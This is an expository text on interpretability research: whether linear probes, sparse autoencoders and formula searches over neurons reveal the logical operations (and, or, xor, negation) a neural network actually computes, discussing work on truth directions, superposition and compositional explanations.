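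## Probing activations for logical combinations

A model's activations might show whether it uses the same "or" for colours and for sizes, which its labels can't show. Researchers usually read activations with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. But the probe can itself compute "and" or "or", so a researcher who decodes a conjunction has to work out whether the network or the probe computed it.

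### Training and testing a linear probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, looked for directions that separate true statements from false ones. One of their datasets has 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They fed each statement to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded the 4,096 activations at the final full stop in each of the model's 32 layers. For every layer they subtracted the average activations and fitted

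P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·*h*))

where *h* is the centred list of activations and *w* is a list of 4,096 weights. Training adjusts *w* until the correct labels become probable, and *w* then gives the direction. They trained on 1,116 statements and tested on the other 478.

A probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Its accuracy on the training statements therefore means little, so the test statements are essential.

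Poulis and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher total than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

### What a threshold can decode

Suppose a network has one direction for *a* ("red") and another for *b* ("square"), each with the value 1 or 0. A probe that gives both a weight of 1 receives *a* + *b*:

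| Object | *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* | Above 0.5? | Above 1.5? | *t* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) | *a* + *b* − 2*t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| red circle | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | 0 | 1 |
| blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | no | 0 | 1 |
| red square | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | yes | 1 | 0 |

If "red" and "square" are separate features that are each 0 or 1, a linear probe can add them and apply a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 decodes "red or square" and a threshold of 1.5 decodes "red and square", although the network has computed neither. A unit for "and" inside the network would compute the same sum, but here the researcher has added that computation with the probe.

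Thresholding the sum of two feature readouts gives their OR or AND only if the network encodes both features cleanly. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, require each feature's readout to stay within some error *ε* of 0 or 1 on every input. The sum of two such readouts is within 2*ε* of 0, 1 or 2, so thresholds of 0.5 for OR and 1.5 for AND both work if *ε* is below 0.25.

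Even when linear probes can decode two features individually, a linear probe may not be able to decode their conjunction. Suppose *x* and *y* can take any values between 0 and 1, *a* means "*x* is above 0.5", and *b* means "*y* is above 0.5". Then "*a* and *b*" is false at (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) but true at their midpoint, (0.6, 0.6). Any straight line that puts the first two points on the "no" side also puts their midpoint there, so no linear probe can decode "*a* and *b*" perfectly.

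A linear probe cannot decode XOR, even when the features are clean. Suppose the probe gives *a* (red) the weight *u* and *b* (square) the weight *v*, and outputs 1 when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold *θ*. It must output 0 for a blue circle, so *θ* is at least 0. It must output 1 for a red circle and for a blue square, so *u* and *v* both exceed *θ*. But then *u* + *v* also exceeds *θ*, and the probe wrongly outputs 1 for a red square. If the four kinds of object are equally common, its accuracy is at most 75%, which it can reach by decoding OR. Of the 16 truth tables for two features, only XOR and its negation have this problem.

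A linear probe can decode the XOR of two binary features *a* and *b* if a layer of the network has one extra unit, *t* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), because *a* + *b* − 2*t* is XOR. Decoding XOR therefore shows that some nonlinear step has already combined the two features, which decoding "and" does not show. It doesn't show that the network computed XOR, because *t* is just "and" and the probe can compute XOR from it.

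For example, a network might have a feature for the basketball player Michael Jordan, and others for the first name "Michael" and the last name "Jordan". A probe could then decode "exactly one of the two names is present" (XOR), which the network may never need. The extra feature doesn't have to be "and". In the ±1 notation used earlier for gradient descent, the polynomials for "and", "or", "nand" and similar operations all contain the product x₁x₂, so any one of them, together with *a* and *b*, is enough to recover XOR.

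### XORs of unrelated features

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) reported that probes can decode XORs that a language model has no obvious reason to compute. Marks took true and false statements about cities, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. At layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, a probe could classify almost perfectly whether a statement started with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. Other pairs of unrelated features gave similar results.

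It would be very strange if this held for all features, because twenty features have more than a million XOR combinations. Marks also argued that linear probes should then generalise badly. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for *a* on data where *b* is always false. In that data, "*a* xor *b*" has the same value as *a*, so the probe gives weight to both directions. When *b* is true, "*a* xor *b*" has the opposite value to *a*. If both directions are equally strong, their contributions cancel and the probe gives the same score whether *a* is true or false.

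In practice, probes often do generalise. A probe for truth that Marks trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's. One explanation is that the network represents the XOR more weakly than the features themselves. Say *a* has an activation of 1 and the XOR only *s*. A probe that points from the average activation for "*a* false" to the average for "*a* true" then computes

*a* + *s*² × (*a* xor *b*)

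With *s* = 0.5, the training scores are 0 and 1.25, so the threshold is 0.625. When *b* becomes true, the scores are 0.25 for "*a* false" and 1 for "*a* true". The gap is smaller, but the probe still classifies every input correctly. Marks's data fit this account, since the XOR of "Alice" and "not" explained much less of the variation in the activations than either feature did.

### Superposition

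A network stores features in superposition when it represents more of them than it has dimensions. It does this by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The features then interfere with one another, but the interference stays small as long as only a few are active at once.

Hänni and colleagues showed that networks can also compute in this compressed way. Their main task is to compute the conjunction of every pair of features. The obvious solution uses one unit per pair, which takes 4,950 units for 100 features. A network can use fewer units if each takes input from a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are active. A single unit's response doesn't identify which features are active, but the average over all the units that take input from both "red" and "square" is close to 1 when both are present and close to 0 otherwise. If the number of active features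 and the tolerated error stay fixed, the required number of units grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

The units don't even need training. These three have weights of +1 or −1, as if a random layer had picked their signs:

| *a* | *b* | *p* = max(0, *a* + *b*) | *q* = max(0, *a* − *b*) | *r* = max(0, *b* − *a*) | (*p* − *q* − *r*)/2 | *q* + *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
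| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A weighted sum of units can give "and" or XOR even when no single unit computes either. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer of random weights contains a readout for the "and" of every pair of features, provided that few features are active at once. They suggest that this may explain Marks's results, and warn that a successful probe for a concept may not be strong evidence that the model uses it.

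*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained small networks on the same task, typically with 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 hidden units. Training produced a dense solution in which every hidden unit contributed to every output. The readout weights looked similar when Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the rest.

Newgas also points out that XOR takes larger readout weights than a single feature. In the three-unit example, the squared weights add up to 2 for XOR and to 0.75 for *a*, which is read out as (*p* + *q* − *r*)/2. Standard probe training penalises large weights, so a probe for *a* will tend to rely on *a* even if *a* and the XOR can't be distinguished in its training data. This is a second reason why probes can generalise.

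Random weights probably don't fully explain why XORs are decodable, though. When Marks repeated the experiment on LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights, probes could still decode "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the XOR of the two was no better than the 75% they could get by predicting "or". A commenter on Marks's post passed artificial features through ten random layers and could decode XOR only if the input contained many copies of each feature. These failures don't contradict Hänni and colleagues' proof, which requires a wide layer and few active features. But they suggest that the decodable XORs come from computations the model learned in training. Marks's preferred guess is that the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with the XOR, and that a probe can add them up.

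Not all models and features show the effect, either. Another commenter, using a different model, decoded "Alice" and the sentiment of a product review with over 90% accuracy, but their XOR with at most 75%. A third commenter proved that decoding all XOR combinations of *N* features takes roughly 2^(*N*/2) dimensions if the features can occur in every combination. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions at each position, too few for 25 such features. So language models may well make the XORs of many prominent pairs decodable, but they can't make all combinations of everything they represent decodable.

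### What each control excludes

Researchers have developed several controls for probes, and each one guards against a different mistake.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a control task with random labels. To check a part-of-speech probe, they assign each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

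One could assign a random label to each of the nine pairs of colour and shape. A probe that learns these labels as well as it learns "red and square" is probably memorising pairs. But a probe that thresholds *a* + *b* would easily pass this control, so high selectivity doesn't show that the network computed the conjunction.

The control is more informative for XOR and parity, because a threshold on the separate inputs can't produce them. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on networks for a parity task reached 99.97% to 100% accuracy, while control probes with shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. The probe must be linear, because one with a hidden layer can compute *t* itself and so find XOR in any network that represents *a* and *b*.

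Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the network encodes each word's identity very clearly.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether a probe's success depends on the network's training. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe to recognise true statements about animals. All four reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the normal weights of Llama-3.1-8B, but scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights. This rules out the probes having created the truth direction by themselves. The comparison provides little evidence about logical operations, because a random network has no information about animals, regardless of how it processes "and".

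Small datasets can make such comparisons misleading. Some of Marks's probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50%, which Marks attributes to the random split between training and test data. Words such as "India" occur equally often in true and false statements overall, so if the training set gets more of the true statements containing "India", the test set gets more of the false ones. A probe that has learned to associate "India" with "true" then does worse than chance on the test set.

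Testing a probe on held-out combinations comes closest to testing for a reusable operation. One could train a probe to detect "both named properties are present" for red squares and blue circles, then test it on green triangles. The probe should succeed if the network computes a common "both are present" signal, and fail if the network has a separate feature for each pair, since those features need not share a direction. However, the probe would also succeed if the network merely added up the number of named properties present.

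### Description length

Accuracy also hides how hard a probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by asking how many bits it takes to send someone the labels if both sides already have the activations. In their online code, the sender transmits the first block of *t*₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next one, and so on:

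length = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ P(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

In an example with 1,000 yes-or-no labels, the first 100 take 100 bits to encode. If the probe then assigns every correct label a probability of 0.95, the other 900 take 0.074 bits each, for a total of about 167 bits. If a different property is harder to decode, its probe might assign the correct label a probability of only 0.6 for the next 400 labels before reaching 0.95. The total is then about 432 bits, even though both probes end up equally good.

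Description length therefore also summarises a learning curve, with the probe as the learner. It resembles the human measure of simplicity too. The Bayesian rule learner gave higher probability to formulas that were short and fitted the labels, and if each symbol halves a formula's prior probability, each symbol adds one bit to the formula's description length. Another version of Voita and Titov's method similarly adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe to the number needed to encode the labels, which rises when the probe predicts them badly.

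However, a formula's length depends on its connectives, while a probe's length depends on how clearly the activations separate the two classes. For XOR in the form *a* + *b* − 2*t*, the probe's length could be short if *t* is strong, and long if the probe has to combine thousands of weak signals to recover *t*. This difference could help distinguish an XOR that the network has learned to compute from an accidental one, but a short probe length doesn't establish which connectives the network has.

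### Negation in language models

Negation makes it useful for a language model to compute something like XOR. For a statement about which country a city is in, let *f* be +1 if the city is in the named country and −1 if it isn't, and let *n* be +1 if the statement doesn't contain "not" and −1 if it does. The truth of the statement is then the product *f* × *n*, where +1 means true. "Paris is not in Australia" is true because both values are −1. No weighted sum of *f* and *n* can separate the true statements from the false ones.

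Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements without "not" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning the probes reliably classified true statements as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way began to work on statements both with and without "not".

Using a method from earlier work by Bürger and colleagues, Poulis and colleagues compared two directions. The general direction separates true from false in the same way whether or not a statement contains "not", while the polarity-dependent one reverses for negated statements. Their approximate shares of the truth-related variation were:

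| Layer | General direction | Polarity-dependent direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

After layer 12, the general direction dominates. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes mostly capture surface features such as the presence of "not". The polarity-dependent direction carries truth multiplied by *n*, which is *f* × *n* × *n*, or simply *f*. A more specific reading is therefore that the early layers represent whether the city and country belong together, and later layers represent that fact combined with the negation. The early signal could still be just a strong association between "Paris" and "France".

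*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found a direction that separates phrases with and without "not" at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, but argues that adding this direction can't explain how models understand negation. Adding a constant to the truth scores of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia" preserves their order, whereas negation has to reverse it.

Bao and colleagues ran a similar test on several models and six topics, counting a probe as successful on a topic if its AUROC on negated statements exceeded 0.5:

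| Model | Topics on which probes generalised to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. This may be right, but they tested only one layer in each model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from how much of its processing each model had completed by the tested layer.

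### Conjunction and disjunction

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on single statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all the probes did better than chance on every topic. They did noticeably better on "and" than on "or" for three of the six topics.

The test can't show that the model applied either connective, so it doesn't establish that the model shares people's greater ease with "and" than with "or". Suppose the activations at the end of the sentence contain only the number of true parts, which is 0, 1 or 2. A conjunction is true only when the count is 2, and a disjunction is true when it is 1 or 2, so for both connectives every true sentence has a higher count than every false one. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so the count alone would score a perfect 1.0 on both. Even a probe that detects only whether the second part is true would score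 0.83 on both, if the four combinations of true and false parts are equally common.

A better test would join the same two statements with different connectives. If one statement is true and the other false, the combined sentence is false with "and" and true with "or". The number of true statements is the same in both cases, so a probe that applied one fixed threshold to that number would get one of them wrong. If a probe got both right, the model must have used the connective in some way.

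Poulis and colleagues found that, at layer 25, probes trained on simple city statements also generalised well to conjunctions. More surprisingly, probes trained on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" did too, with an average AUROC of 0.96 across simple, negated and conjoined city statements. The direction is therefore unlikely to depend on particular words about cities. However, a direction that only tracked how many parts of a conjunction are true would still separate true conjunctions from false ones.

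Probes performed worse when comparing a count with one threshold could not determine whether a statement was true. For statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, a probe trained on the same kind of statement reached an AUROC of 0.82, and one trained on lists of two cities reached 0.57. A single threshold can't separate a count of exactly 2 from both lower and higher counts. XOR is the smallest case of this problem, since it means "exactly one of two". The longer sentences may also have been harder for other reasons.

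### Which features are the atoms?

All these examples started from features the researcher had chosen. That choice was fairly safe in the wudsy experiment, because Piantadosi and colleagues built the objects from shapes, colours and sizes. In a network, researchers first have to find the features, and which ones count as composite depends on what they find.

Suppose a network represents *a* and *c*, where *c* = *a* xor *b*. An analyst who starts from *a* and *b* will say that the network has computed an XOR. But *b* = *a* xor *c*, so an analyst who starts from *a* and *c* will say that *c* is basic and *b* is the composite. Formula lengths in {and, or, not} change accordingly:

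| Concept | Shortest formula from *a* and *b* | Symbols | Shortest formula from *a* and *c* | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | *b* | 1 | (*a* or *c*) and not (*a* and *c*) | 8 |
| *c* | (*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*) | 8 | *c* | 1 |
| *a* and *b* | *a* and *b* | 3 | *a* and not *c* | 4 |
| *a* or *b* | *a* or *b* | 3 | *a* or *c* | 3 |

Statements about whether a city is in a country, some of them negated, are a real example. A statement's truth is the XOR of whether the city is in the country and whether the statement contains "not", but whether the city is in the country is equally the XOR of the statement's truth and whether it contains "not". In early layers the city's location looks like the more basic feature, and in later layers truth does, so there may be no single set of atomic features for the whole network.

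The number of possible starting sets of atoms grows quickly with the number of features. If we count only the sets that can be converted into each other with XOR, there are 3 for two features, 28 for three and 840 for four.

Probes can't determine which of *a*, *b* and *c* are basic, because all three can be decodable at once. Two dimensions are enough for this if the point for one combination of *a* and *b* lies inside the triangle formed by the points for the other three. Treating the strongest directions as basic would classify "Alice" and "not" correctly in Marks's data, but a commenter on the post notes that training could make a useful XOR, such as truth, as strong as a basic feature.

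Sparse autoencoders choose features by sparsity. They learn a large set of directions and try to reconstruct each activation pattern from only a few of them. This favours *a* and *b* if both are rare. When each is independently present in 1% of inputs, their XOR, *c*, is present in 1.98%, so describing the inputs with *a* and *c* takes about 50% more active features than describing them with *a* and *b*. But if *a* and *b* are each present half the time, as "Alice" and "not" were in Marks's experiment, *c* is also present half the time, and the two pairs are equally sparse. Hänni and colleagues say it is still an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

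## Searching for a formula that describes a unit

One can start with a single unit and search for the logical formula that best matches when it is active, whereas probing starts with a property and tests for it in the activations. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) ran this search on one network that classifies images and another that compares sentences. For example, the search matched one unit in the image network to the formula "(water or river) and not blue". Mu and Andreas chose the connectives and concepts before the search began, so the formula is not direct evidence about the operations inside the network.

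### From activations to a formula

The image network, ResNet-18, had learned to recognise scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, each of which produces a separate activation for every region of an image. Mu and Andreas showed it a second set of images, in which annotators had marked the pixels belonging to 1,105 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. They then took these steps for each unit:

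1. Stretch the unit's map of activations to the size of the image, so that every pixel has an activation.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, and call the unit "on" at those pixels.
3. Score each concept by how well its pixels match the pixels where the unit is on.
4. Combine the best-scoring concepts into longer formulas and score those.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

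IoU = (pixels where the unit is on and the formula is true) / (pixels where the unit is on or the formula is true)

If a unit is on at 100 pixels, "water" is true of 200 pixels, and 50 pixels are in both groups, the IoU is 50/250, or 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match.

There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. It keeps the ten best formulas, joins each one to every concept with "and", "or" or "and not", and keeps the ten best results for the next round. The search could reach the water formula by starting with "water", adding "or river" and then adding "and not blue". A formula's length here means the number of concepts in it.

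The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit's best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula scored 0.17 and included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, so the unit seems to respond to sports fields in general.

These IoU scores are low. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found that three-concept formulas covered on average only 15% of the pixels where a unit was on. The threshold partly explains the low IoU. If a unit is on at 0.5% of pixels and a concept covers 5%, their IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if the unit is on only inside that concept.

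The rise in score with formula length is also weak evidence that units compute long formulas. A search that allows up to ten concepts includes all the shorter formulas, so the best available score on the same images cannot fall. Some added terms look accidental. In the sentence network, one unit's formula was true if the second sentence contained "nobody" and the first did not contain "hair", an adverb or "'s". "Nobody" makes sense as a cue, but "not hair" probably reflects which sentences happened to be in the data.

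### What the formulas reveal

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 image units by hand. They judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as kinds of tower, and 10 had formulas of the form "this and not that".

The other 28 units responded to something recognisable that the formula described only indirectly. One had the formula "cradle or bus or fire escape", and Mu and Andreas concluded that it detected vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. With such a label, the formula could have been a single concept, so the "or"s may come from the missing label and not from anything the network does.

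The sentence network decides whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Here most concepts were the presence of a particular word in either sentence, and Mu and Andreas counted a unit as on when its activation was above zero. Many units responded to crude cues. One was active when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it made the network more likely to answer "contradiction".

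Mu and Andreas first tested whether the formulas were useful by measuring the whole network's accuracy on inputs where a given unit was on. Accuracy rose with the unit's IoU in the image network (a correlation of 0.31) but fell with it in the sentence network (−0.60), presumably because units that a few words can describe rely on shortcuts. A formula that fits a unit well therefore doesn't guarantee that the unit does something sensible.

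Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to construct misleading inputs. The unit for non-blue water contributed to the answer "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto". Adding "nobody" to a sentence made the other network wrongly answer "contradiction". These examples show that the formulas can predict errors, but changing an input affects many units at once. The "grotto" error also occurred in other networks trained on the same images, so it can't depend on that one unit in ResNet-18. Mu and Andreas suggest that the models had learned a bias in the training data, and warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

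### Below the highest activations

The top 0.5% of activations is a small part of what a unit does. La Rosa and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for a three-concept formula for each range. To make the search feasible, they estimated scores first, which cut the number of formulas they had to score exactly from about 40,000 per unit to 129.

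Averaged over the five ranges, the IoU was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for the original method at the same length. The formulas also matched the unit somewhere in 60% of the images where it had activations in the relevant range, up from 14%. But the separate ranges give a less favourable picture:

| Activation range | Average IoU | Images covered by the formula | Units with a default formula |
|---|---|---|---|
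| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 99% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 91% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 56% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 35% | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 21% | 0% |

A default formula, such as "black or blue or grey", is true of so many pixels that it matches almost anything. When La Rosa and colleagues repeated the search on untrained networks, they found default formulas in every range. The ranges with the best scores are therefore the least informative, and they raise the average. The search always returns a best-fitting formula, so researchers need to compare the results with those from untrained networks to tell whether the formula means anything.

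The formulas are more specific in the higher ranges, and they often differ from one range to the next. One unit responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of units to be polysemantic across all five ranges, though they stress that this judgement is subjective. Any formula that treats a unit as either on or off omits these differences.

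### How often beam search misses the best formula

Beam search can discard a concept that scores badly alone but would have scored well in combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) measured how often this matters by finding the true optimum. Formulas of up to three concepts, built from 1,198 concepts and three connectives, give about 15 billion candidates. For each partial formula, the algorithm calculates an upper limit on the IoU that any extension could reach. If this limit is lower than a score that some other formula is certain to reach, the algorithm drops the partial formula and all of its extensions. On ResNet-18, it had to compute exact scores for only about 47 formulas per unit. It took 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as the original beam search.

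Beam search with a beam of five missed the optimum for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. In one unusually large miss, it returned "balcony interior or control tower or dinette", with an IoU of 0.088, when the best formula was "(table and dining room) or balcony interior", with an IoU of 0.100. Across the units where beam search missed the optimum, the best formulas raised the average IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18 and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. La Rosa and Gilpin treat units below 0.04 as uninterpretable, so many of the missed optima in DenseNet-161 probably weren't worth finding.

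For identifying a unit's connectives, tied scores are more worrying than a search that misses the highest-scoring formula. In 27% of the disagreements in DenseNet-161, or about one unit in ten, both searches found the same concepts and the same score but connected the concepts differently. La Rosa and Gilpin give the example of "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room" and "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". These formulas differ only for ball pits in dining rooms, and the dataset contains none. Even a search guaranteed to find the highest score can't determine which formula the unit follows if the images don't distinguish them.

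### What the search cannot return

Suppose a unit computes the xor of two concepts, A and B, and the four combinations of A and B are equally common. The unit is on in two of the four cases. The scores of the available formulas follow directly from the definition of IoU:

| Formula | Cases where it is true | Cases shared with the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
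| A and not B | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A or B | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |

The search would return "A or B", and a score of 2/3 would look excellent next to the usual 0.1.

A longer formula doesn't help express xor. According to La Rosa and Gilpin, methods of this kind typically assume that each concept appears only once in a formula. A formula that uses A and B once each joins them with a single "and" or "or", perhaps with some negations, so it is true in either one or three of the four cases. Xor is true in two, so no such formula can express it.

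The methods also assume that formulas grow one concept at a time, which excludes xor even if concepts may repeat. The last step would have to add "and" or "or" followed by A, B or one of their negations. If it adds "and A", the whole formula can be true only when A is true, but xor is sometimes true when A is false. If it adds "or A", the whole formula is true whenever A is true, but xor is false when A and B are both true. The same problem arises with B and the negations. Writing xor requires joining two compound formulas, as in "(A and not B) or (B and not A)".

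These conclusions follow from the rules of the search, assuming that no other concept in the list helps. If the dataset had a label C for "both A and B", the search could return "(A or B) and not C", which is exactly xor.

Piantadosi and colleagues also had to choose a basis with human data, but they compared several languages on held-out answers. Mu and Andreas fixed the connectives and reported the best formula for the same images used in the search. The frequency of "and" and "or" in their results can't show that a network uses these connectives more than others, because no others were available.

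La Rosa and Gilpin require that a connective never turn two false inputs into a true output, which rules out nand, nor, "iff" and "implies". Most pixels contain neither of any two given concepts, so a formula that is true when both are absent would cover nearly the whole dataset and score badly. Xor meets the requirement, and their algorithm could accommodate it if someone worked out the necessary limits on the score. They say someone should show that networks can learn the relationships the rule excludes before researchers add operators for them. That is reasonable, but a search that lacks an operator can't supply such evidence, since a search without xor, for example, would describe an xor unit as "or".

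Adding xor might still make little difference on ordinary photographs. If A and B each cover 1% of pixels independently, xor is true of 1.98% and "or" of 1.99%, so "A or B" scores 0.995 for an xor unit. If the two concepts never overlap, the score is 1. One of the datasets that La Rosa and Gilpin used has no overlapping labels. On such data, "A and B" is never true and "A and not B" is the same as A, so only "or" can improve a formula. La Rosa and colleagues observed that "or" connected most of the concepts in their three-concept formulas, perhaps partly because overlaps are scarce.

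A fairer test would run the search with several sets of connectives, allow the same number of symbols in each, and score the results on new images. Those images would need to include many cases where A and B occur together, because only those cases distinguish "or" from "xor". Artificial images of coloured shapes would do this better than photographs.

### Changing the list of concepts

Human annotation limits the search to concepts that someone has already marked. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes this limit by letting the user type in any list of concepts. A separate model then marks the pixels that belong to each concept, and the formula search proceeds as before.

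For ResNet-18's highest activations, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's labels and 0.070 with human ones, but only 56% of the concepts in the resulting formulas were the same. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" in one formula and "video player" in the other. In other cases, neither list had a word for the visual pattern the unit responded to, and the two formulas used different substitutes.

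The new method was most useful for a network that identifies bird species, for which no suitable human labels were available. The IoU for the highest activations was 0.077 with a list of species, colours and body parts. When La Rosa and Gilpin instead used human-labelled photographs of ordinary scenes, it was 0.052, and the concepts included pool tables and cars. The 100 participants in a study rated the relevance of the formulas from the bird list at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 1.51 for those from the ordinary scenes.

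Users can also revise the list of concepts. One unit of the scene network was labeled "trade name", but it seemed to activate on shop windows, which weren't on the list. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the new formula included them and had a higher IoU. The revision improved the description, but it also makes it harder to draw conclusions about connectives, because the formula changed while the network stayed the same.

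### Do sparse autoencoders supply better units?

So many units respond to unrelated things that single units may be the wrong place to look for features. The directions that a sparse autoencoder learns are an alternative. In a common version, the autoencoder is a second network that takes a list of activations *h* from the first and calculates

*f* = max(0, *Wh* + *b*)

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ + *c*

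Each *f*ᵢ is a latent, and its direction *d*ᵢ has length 1. There are usually many more latents than units in the original layer. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions to minimise the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ(*f*₁ + … + *f*ₘ), which keeps most latents at zero for each input.

If each latent stood for one basic property, the latents would be better atoms for formulas than concepts from a human-made list. One could then search for formulas that connect the latents of one layer to those of the next. The autoencoder doesn't provide these formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin point out that it describes what a whole layer represents but usually can't identify complex relationships between the concepts without further tools.

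The penalty can also create exceptions that look like logical operations. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word. A latent might respond to words that start with S but not to a particular word, such as "short", that has its own latent. They call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

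A small calculation shows why the penalty favors this. Let *p* be the direction for "starts with S" and *q* the direction for whatever else distinguishes "short", with both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activations for "short" are then *p* + *q*. An autoencoder with one latent for each direction needs a value of 1 on both, so the sum in the penalty is 2. If the second latent instead points along *p* + *q*, it can reconstruct "short" by itself with a value of √2, or about 1.41. If the S latent is also off, which a negative weight on *q* in *W* can ensure, the reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower.

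The S latent now means "starts with S, except 'short'", which has the form "A and not B". A formula search on the latents would correctly return "and not", but the exception comes from the autoencoder's training. The network's own activations still contain *p* for "short", as they do for every other S word. The ten image units with formulas like "this and not that" don't have this particular problem, because Mu and Andreas analysed the network's own units.

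In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) question whether there is a single correct list of latents. They inserted latents from a large autoencoder into a smaller one and found that some improved its reconstructions, so the smaller list had been incomplete. They also trained another autoencoder on the larger autoencoder's latent directions, and it broke many of them into more general parts, so those latents were not atomic. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

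The coloured shapes make the consequence for formulas clear. Suppose that the activations for a red square are the sum of a red direction and a square direction, as in the calculation for "short". With room for only six latents, an autoencoder can represent three colours and three shapes. With room for nine, the penalty favours one latent for each pair, since each object then needs one active latent with a value of 1.41 instead of two with a sum of 2. The formula lengths change as follows:

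| Concept | Six latents (colours and shapes) | Nine latents (pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1 symbol | 5 symbols: red square or red circle or red triangle |
| red and square | 3 symbols | 1 symbol |

The researcher's choice of autoencoder size thus determines whether "red and square" is a combination or an atom. The latents can still reveal properties that nobody thought to list, and a finding that holds across several sizes deserves more confidence. But counting connectives in formulas over one set of latents can't show which operations the network itself uses.

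The Einstein example also just adds directions. As with a linear probe, such a sum can serve as "and" or "or", so a researcher has to look at how later layers use it.

### A conjunctive unit is not a conjunction operator

Even a perfect formula only describes when a unit is on and does not show that the network has the formula's connectives as primitives. In the earlier example of a network with nine dedicated units, the search would give each unit a formula such as "red and square" with an IoU of 1, although the network has no shared operator.

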